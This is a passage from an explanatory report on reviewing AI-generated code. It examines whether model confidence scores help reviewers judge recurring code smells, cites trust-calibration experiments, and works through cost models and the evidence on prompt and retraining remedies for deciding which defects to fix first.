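If a score is informative, people can use it to decide when to trust a machine. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested this with 72 participants and the same kind of income prediction. Each participant made 40 predictions, spread evenly over five levels of AI confidence from 50% to 100%. Half of them saw the confidence as a message saying how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were accurate.

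Participants who saw the AI's confidence used its prediction more often when the confidence was above 80%. Showing the confidence made little difference when it was between 50% and 80%. This counts against the idea that middling scores have the most influence, although the experiment did not measure how unsure participants were beforehand.

The participants got better at choosing when to rely on the AI, but their final decisions were no more accurate. When the AI was confident, they already agreed with it on most cases, so they had few errors to correct. When it was not confident, they were no better at the task than the AI. The score helped them see when to doubt the AI, but that is useful only if a person has information that the AI lacks. Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants such information by hiding marital status from the AI in some conditions, but this made no clear difference.

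The effect of showing an AI's confidence varies. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people answering questions with AI teammates, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, and its effect depended substantially on the quality of the AI's explanation. The same paper cites a medical experiment in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with an AI that gave its confidence than with one that did not. A score can therefore improve decisions, but the income experiment shows that accurate scores and sensible trust are not enough.

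### Learning what a score means

People can learn to correct for a misleading score if they find out how often it is right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 participants moving dots for a second, then an AI's answer about which colour had more dots, along with its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told whether it was. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed over the 50 trials only by learning what the confidence meant.

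The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI that was roughly calibrated, overconfident, underconfident or reversed, so that high confidence meant it was probably wrong. In every condition the AI was right half the time, and a perfect observer could have judged whether it was right with 97% accuracy.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
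|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers described each participant's interpretation with the formula

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where *c* is the AI's stated confidence, *v* is how likely the participant thinks the AI is to be right, *b* is their general trust and *w* is how strongly they respond to the score. With the average starting values (*b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69), a stated 50% means about 65% to the participant, 90% means 89% and 20% means 41%. People began by trusting the AI too much when its confidence was low.

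After each trial the participant corrects these values in proportion to their surprise. For general trust, the correction is

$$b_{\text{new}}=b+\alpha(g-v)$$

where *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is how fast the participant learns. The correction for *w* also depends on the stated confidence. Neither is possible without *g*. For a developer who sees a PSC, the equivalent of *g* is whether the model repeats the smell, which ordinary code review almost never reveals.

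The reversed condition is closest to PSC because a high PSC is meant as a warning. Even with immediate feedback, 44% of participants in this condition got no more than 60% of the last 20 trials right, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. But nobody had told them about the reversal, and an explanation like the one in Velasco and colleagues' survey may prevent some of the confusion.

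### Were the affected smells ambiguous?

Velasco and colleagues base their claim about ambiguous cases on the differences between smells. The unused variable (average relative PSC 0.43), unused argument (0.27) and redefined built-in (0.19) each had at least one significant change. The old string notation (0.88) and dangerous default (0.03) had none. At first sight, the score mattered only when it was intermediate.

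This pattern could easily be a coincidence, since three smells chosen at random from the five would be the middle three one time in ten. The scores are also dataset averages, not the scores that participants saw. Even the averages fit the pattern only loosely, because 0.19 is closer to 0.03 than to the 0.5 threshold, and the 0.03 may reflect the function's opening line more than the dangerous default.

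Whether a case is ambiguous depends on what the reviewer believes before seeing the score, not on whether the score is intermediate. If PSC is informative, a score of 0.88 should move an unsure reviewer further than 0.43, just as Zhang and colleagues found the clearest effect at high confidence. But the survey found no detectable effect for the smell with the highest average score.

Velasco and colleagues also describe the affected smells as subtle issues, like variable usage and naming. But the dangerous default is arguably the subtlest of the five, because nothing on the line looks wrong to a programmer who doesn't know the rule. An unused variable is easy to understand by comparison.

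The survey did not measure ambiguity beforehand, but the control group rated their confidence in each judgement without seeing a score, and those ratings could provide a rough measure. The claim would be supported if the group was least sure about the three affected smells, and weakened if it was least sure about the dangerous default. However, the paper reports only the comparisons between groups, and five smells would allow only a crude test.

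A larger effect among unsure people could also be partly due to the limits of the rating scale. Someone who has already given a smell the highest rating cannot raise it after seeing the score, while someone in the middle can move either way. The claim remains a reasonable hypothesis, but the survey is not good evidence for it.

### What a useful score would need

A score can improve an attribution only if it contains information the reviewer doesn't already have. Suppose a reviewer thinks an unused argument is 75% likely to be systematic, because the prompt listed arguments that the function didn't need. The score may be high for the same reason, since a model can easily predict names it has just seen in the prompt. If so, a reviewer who treats the score as new evidence and triples the odds again will reach 90%, with no better chance of being right.

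The reviewer also has to know what the score means. Zhang and colleagues' message about how often the model was right on similar cases is a good example to follow. A similar message for PSC could read, for example, "The model repeats smells with this score in seven of ten new programs." Reviewers would then not have to work out whether a high score is good or bad, or understand token probabilities. But a tool could display this message only after someone had compared PSC with real recurrence counts.

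Feedback would let reviewers check the message against experience, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that it would also keep reviewers' confidence closer to their accuracy. Reviewers would not need feedback on every defect. A team could rerun the prompts behind 50 known defects 20 times each, generating 1,000 programs, and have reviewers practise on the results. Li and Steyvers' participants learned a great deal in 50 trials, although a single number beside some dots is much simpler than a score beside code. The team would probably have to repeat the exercise for each new model, because the same score can mean something different.

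The practice set should include defects on which reviewers disagree or feel unsure, because those are the cases where a score can change the best answer. Reviewers would record whether they think each defect is systematic or incidental, both before and after seeing its score, and the team would check both answers against the counts. If reviewers were no more accurate on these defects after seeing the scores, the team would have good reason to leave scores out of its reviews, even if reviewers said the scores made them more confident.

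## How should the cause of a defect affect what gets fixed first?

A reviewer who finds a defect must decide how soon to repair the code and whether to change something upstream to prevent the defect from recurring. The cause matters mainly for the second decision, because the harm done by this instance of the defect doesn't depend on whether the model will write it again. An incidental defect usually needs only the repair. A systematic one may also justify rewriting the prompt, adding an automatic check, switching to another model or retraining the current one. It is also a reason to search the model's earlier code for copies that reviewers may have missed.

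### The cost of recurrence

In an invented example, a flaw takes 10 minutes to fix, a model writes 200 similar functions a month, and an automatic rule to prevent the flaw would take 4 hours to build. If 40% of the functions contain the flaw, the team makes 80 repairs a month, which take 800 minutes. If 1% contain it, two repairs take 20 minutes. The time the rule needs to pay for itself, in months, is

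$$\frac{B}{n\,r\,m}$$

where *B* is the time to build the rule, *n* the number of functions a month, *r* the recurrence rate and *m* the time per repair. That comes to about nine days at 40% and a year at 1%.

A rough estimate of the rate is often enough to decide whether to build the rule. If the flaw appears in 8 of 20 new programs, the true rate could be as low as 22%, but repairs would still take 440 minutes a month and the rule would be worth building. If it appears in 1 of 20, repairs could take anywhere from about 20 to 480 minutes a month, so the team should generate more programs before deciding.

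False alarms can cancel the benefit. Suppose the rule wrongly flags 10% of clean functions and each false alarm takes 2 minutes to dismiss. At 1% recurrence, false alarms take about 40 minutes a month, twice the time the rule saves. At 40%, they take 24 minutes, which hardly matters. False alarms also put developers off such tools. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (Wadhams, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on tools that scan code for security flaws, and nearly twice as many mentioned false alarms as any other problem.

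Rules often already exist for common smells. Pylint, for example, can report unused variables as soon as a team switches it on, so the team gains little by first working out whether they are systematic. Paul and colleagues found that violations are concentrated in a small number of smells, so a few rules can also cover much of the problem. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, found a similar pattern. They ran automatic checkers on code before and after 302,579 commits (recorded sets of changes) that AI assistants had made or helped to make in public projects, and five rules accounted for 31% of the new code smells.

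### A rare flaw that should come first

A team that ranked defects only by frequency would fix the worst ones last. In Liu and colleagues' data, 8.5% of commits introduced a code smell, 1.7% a security issue and 0.5% an error that could make the program fail. In one of the security issues, GitHub Copilot wrote code for Microsoft's data-formulator project that inserted a user-supplied table name directly into a database query. An attacker could have used that name to add commands to the query. The flaw stayed in the project for several weeks.

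Suppose a flaw like this appears in 1% of the team's 200 functions, and each copy that reviewers miss has a 1% chance of leading to a break-in that takes 500 hours to deal with. The expected loss from a missed copy is 5 hours, while repairing it takes 10 minutes. The team should fix the flaw before any of the month's 80 unused variables, even if the model never writes it again.

The possible loss also changes the case for prevention. If reviewers miss a share *u* of the copies and each missed copy has an expected loss *L*, the monthly cost is

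$$n\,r\,[(1-u)\,m+u\,L]$$

If half the copies are missed, the total is 310 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for repairs alone. At a recurrence rate of 1%, a rule that takes four hours to write would save that much time within a month.

These figures depend on how likely an attack is, which a checker's warning doesn't show. The security issues Liu and colleagues counted include risky patterns that nobody could exploit in the current version of the code. But the assistants introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed, while fixing slightly more code smells than they introduced. That is a reason for reviewers to leave simple clean-up to the tools and spend their time on security.

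### Choosing where to intervene

A high recurrence rate shows that a defect may be worth preventing, but it doesn't show where the defect comes from. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers and found that few studies change one property of the training data while keeping the model and its settings the same. Model developers also often don't disclose their training data, so a team can rarely trace a recurring defect to its source.

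The team can still try the easiest remedy first and then count the defect again in new programs. If rewording the prompt doesn't help, switching models might, though that is more likely to help with invented package names than with vulnerabilities that many models share. An automatic check works whatever the defect's cause, as long as it can detect the defect. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025) cites a study in which code that manual review had confirmed was insecure often passed two standard security checkers.

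### Prompts that name the smell

Velasco and colleagues tested whether a prompt can discourage particular code smells. They had CodeLlama complete Python functions, using 500 new examples for each of three smells. One prompt contained only the function, and the other added an instruction to avoid the listed smells.

| Smell | Median PSC, function only | Median PSC, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
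| Raising an overly general exception | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Missing final newline | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Unused import | 0.52 | 0.23 |

Velasco and colleagues conclude that the instruction reduced the model's tendency to generate smells. But they report only the scores, not how many completions contained each smell. The scores and the counts can move in opposite directions because a completion without the smell has no score. Suppose 100 completions contain an unused import, half with a score of 0.3 and half with 0.8. An instruction that prevented all the low-scoring ones would halve the number of smells but raise the median score from 0.55 to 0.80.

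Prompts also affect the scores inconsistently. Fuller prompts lowered the score for a missing final newline by about 0.5 when the researchers scored existing code, but by 0.04 here, where the model wrote the code. The fullest of those prompts, which listed smells to avoid, raised the score for a dangerous default value by 0.19.

Naming a smell in the prompt is still worth trying because it takes little time. If an instruction takes ten minutes to write and lowers the recurrence rate from 40% to 30%, it saves the team in the example 200 minutes a month. The team would have to count the smells to know whether the instruction had worked.

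### Training on cleaned code

Two studies of retraining did count defects. In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with about 450,000 Python functions from public projects, in which the checker SonarQube found 203,180 code smells. They had a language model rewrite the affected code, which removed 91.6% of the smells. They then made two versions of each of three existing models, one trained further on the original functions and the other on the cleaned ones, and had each version write 1,000 new functions.

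| Model | Smells before further training | After training on original code | After training on cleaned code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 152 | 159 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 137 | 167 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 126 | 154 | 26 |

The middle column shows that further training alone did not reduce smells, whereas cleaning the data cut them by 61% to 83%. Badly formed names account for about two-thirds of the reduction, so the result is stronger evidence about naming than about the rarer smells.

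Cleaning the code probably broke some functions, since 91.3% of the rewrites preserved the code's behaviour in 50 projects with working tests. This did not make the models worse at filling in a missing line of code. The Qwen model passed the tests 88.3% of the time after training on cleaned code, compared with 78.7% after training on the original code and 81.6% before any of this training.

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) removed faulty functions from the training data instead of rewriting them. They trained a small DeepSeek-Coder model on 4.4 million Python functions, then trained a second copy without the 6% that the checker Semgrep had flagged as low-quality or syntactically wrong. Both models then wrote code for the same 551,641 functions. The share of generated functions with at least one quality issue fell from 5.85% to 2.16%, while the share of problems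 solved on a standard programming test barely changed (51% and 50%).

The more serious types of issue fell least. The published shares imply that breaches of good practice fell by about 75% and maintainability issues by 71%, but security issues by only 45% and correctness issues by 32%. Security issues therefore made up 12.3% of the remaining issues, up from 6.9% before.

Each study used the same checker to clean the data and judge the results, so neither can show whether defects the checker misses also became rarer.

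Retraining is hard to justify for a single team. The model trained on cleaned data would save the team in the example about 21 repairs, or three and a half hours, a month compared with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite before any further training. Training it took 144 hours on four data-centre processors, and the data had to be cleaned first. The company that makes a model has far more to gain, because every user benefits from the change.

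### How developers choose what to repair

Xue and colleagues also gave a questionnaire to ten developers, each with more than five years' experience. The developers read a description of each type of smell and saw model-written code with and without it. They accepted 83.3% of the clean snippets as they were and chose to rework 76.7% of the smelly ones. 75% preferred to repair commented-out code by hand, while 71% preferred to use a language model for overly complex code.

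These results are weak evidence about ordinary reviews, because the developers had just read what was wrong with the code. The figures also don't quite fit the description of the study. Ten people judging seven types of smell would give 70 answers, and neither 83.3% nor 76.7% of 70 is a whole number. Commented-out code also isn't one of the seven types listed. Since the developers judged each snippet separately, their answers can't show what they would fix first.

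Research on warnings from static-analysis tools, which check code without running it, is better evidence on ranking. *How Developers Engage with Static Analysis Tools in Different Contexts* (Palomba, 2019) surveyed 56 developers, about 39 of whom said how they choose which warnings to look at. Severity was the most common factor, with 35% to 49% of answers depending on the stage of work, followed by team policy with 27% to 31%. Recurrence was not among the five factors the survey suggested, which may explain why it was not prominent in the answers.

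Developers' practice only partly matches these answers. *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* (Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams, 2019) tracked warnings from the tool Coverity in five large projects, including Linux and Firefox. Developers fixed a median of 36.7% of the warnings. The typical fix changed only four lines but took a median of 96 days to arrive. More severe warnings may have disappeared sooner, but only in some of the projects. *Memory Error Detection in Security Testing* (2021) found a median wait of 77 days for warnings about memory errors, which have above-average severity ratings among published vulnerabilities.

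Developers may choose what to fix first partly by how easy it is to fix. *Sorald* (2021), which describes a tool for repairing SonarQube warnings, cites evidence that developers prefer warnings they know how to fix. It also cites an argument that SonarQube's severity levels don't show a warning's actual impact. A team that follows its tool's ranking may therefore still fix the wrong defects first.

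### When a low score reassures

A confidence score could make this worse. Some participants in Velasco and colleagues' survey wrote that low scores reassured them. Even if PSC predicted recurrence, which nobody has shown, a low score would mean only that the model is unlikely to repeat the flaw, and the flaw could still need urgent repair.

The AI agent Devin introduced a bug into Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages. Devin's code passed on a variable called `cache` that the function had never defined, so the program failed whenever it reached that line. According to Liu and colleagues, the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. Knowing whether Devin often makes this mistake could help prevent the next one, but this function needed repairing either way.

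*Enhancing Code Quality with Generative AI* (2025) lists lack of time, apparent irrelevance and fatigue as reasons developers ignore warnings, and cautions that a seemingly unimportant problem can grow into a vulnerability. A low confidence score may make a warning seem even less relevant. It could also affect the quality of the repair, since Tahaei, Vaniea and colleagues (2021) found that developers who thought a vulnerability was more severe answered questions about it more accurately, though their study did not involve confidence scores.

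A review tool could reduce the risk by separating the two decisions. The reviewer would first decide how urgent the repair is, based on what the flaw could do and without seeing any score. The tool would then show evidence of whether the flaw recurs, preferably a count of how often it appears in new programs, when the team decides whether to change the prompt, add a check or look for another model.
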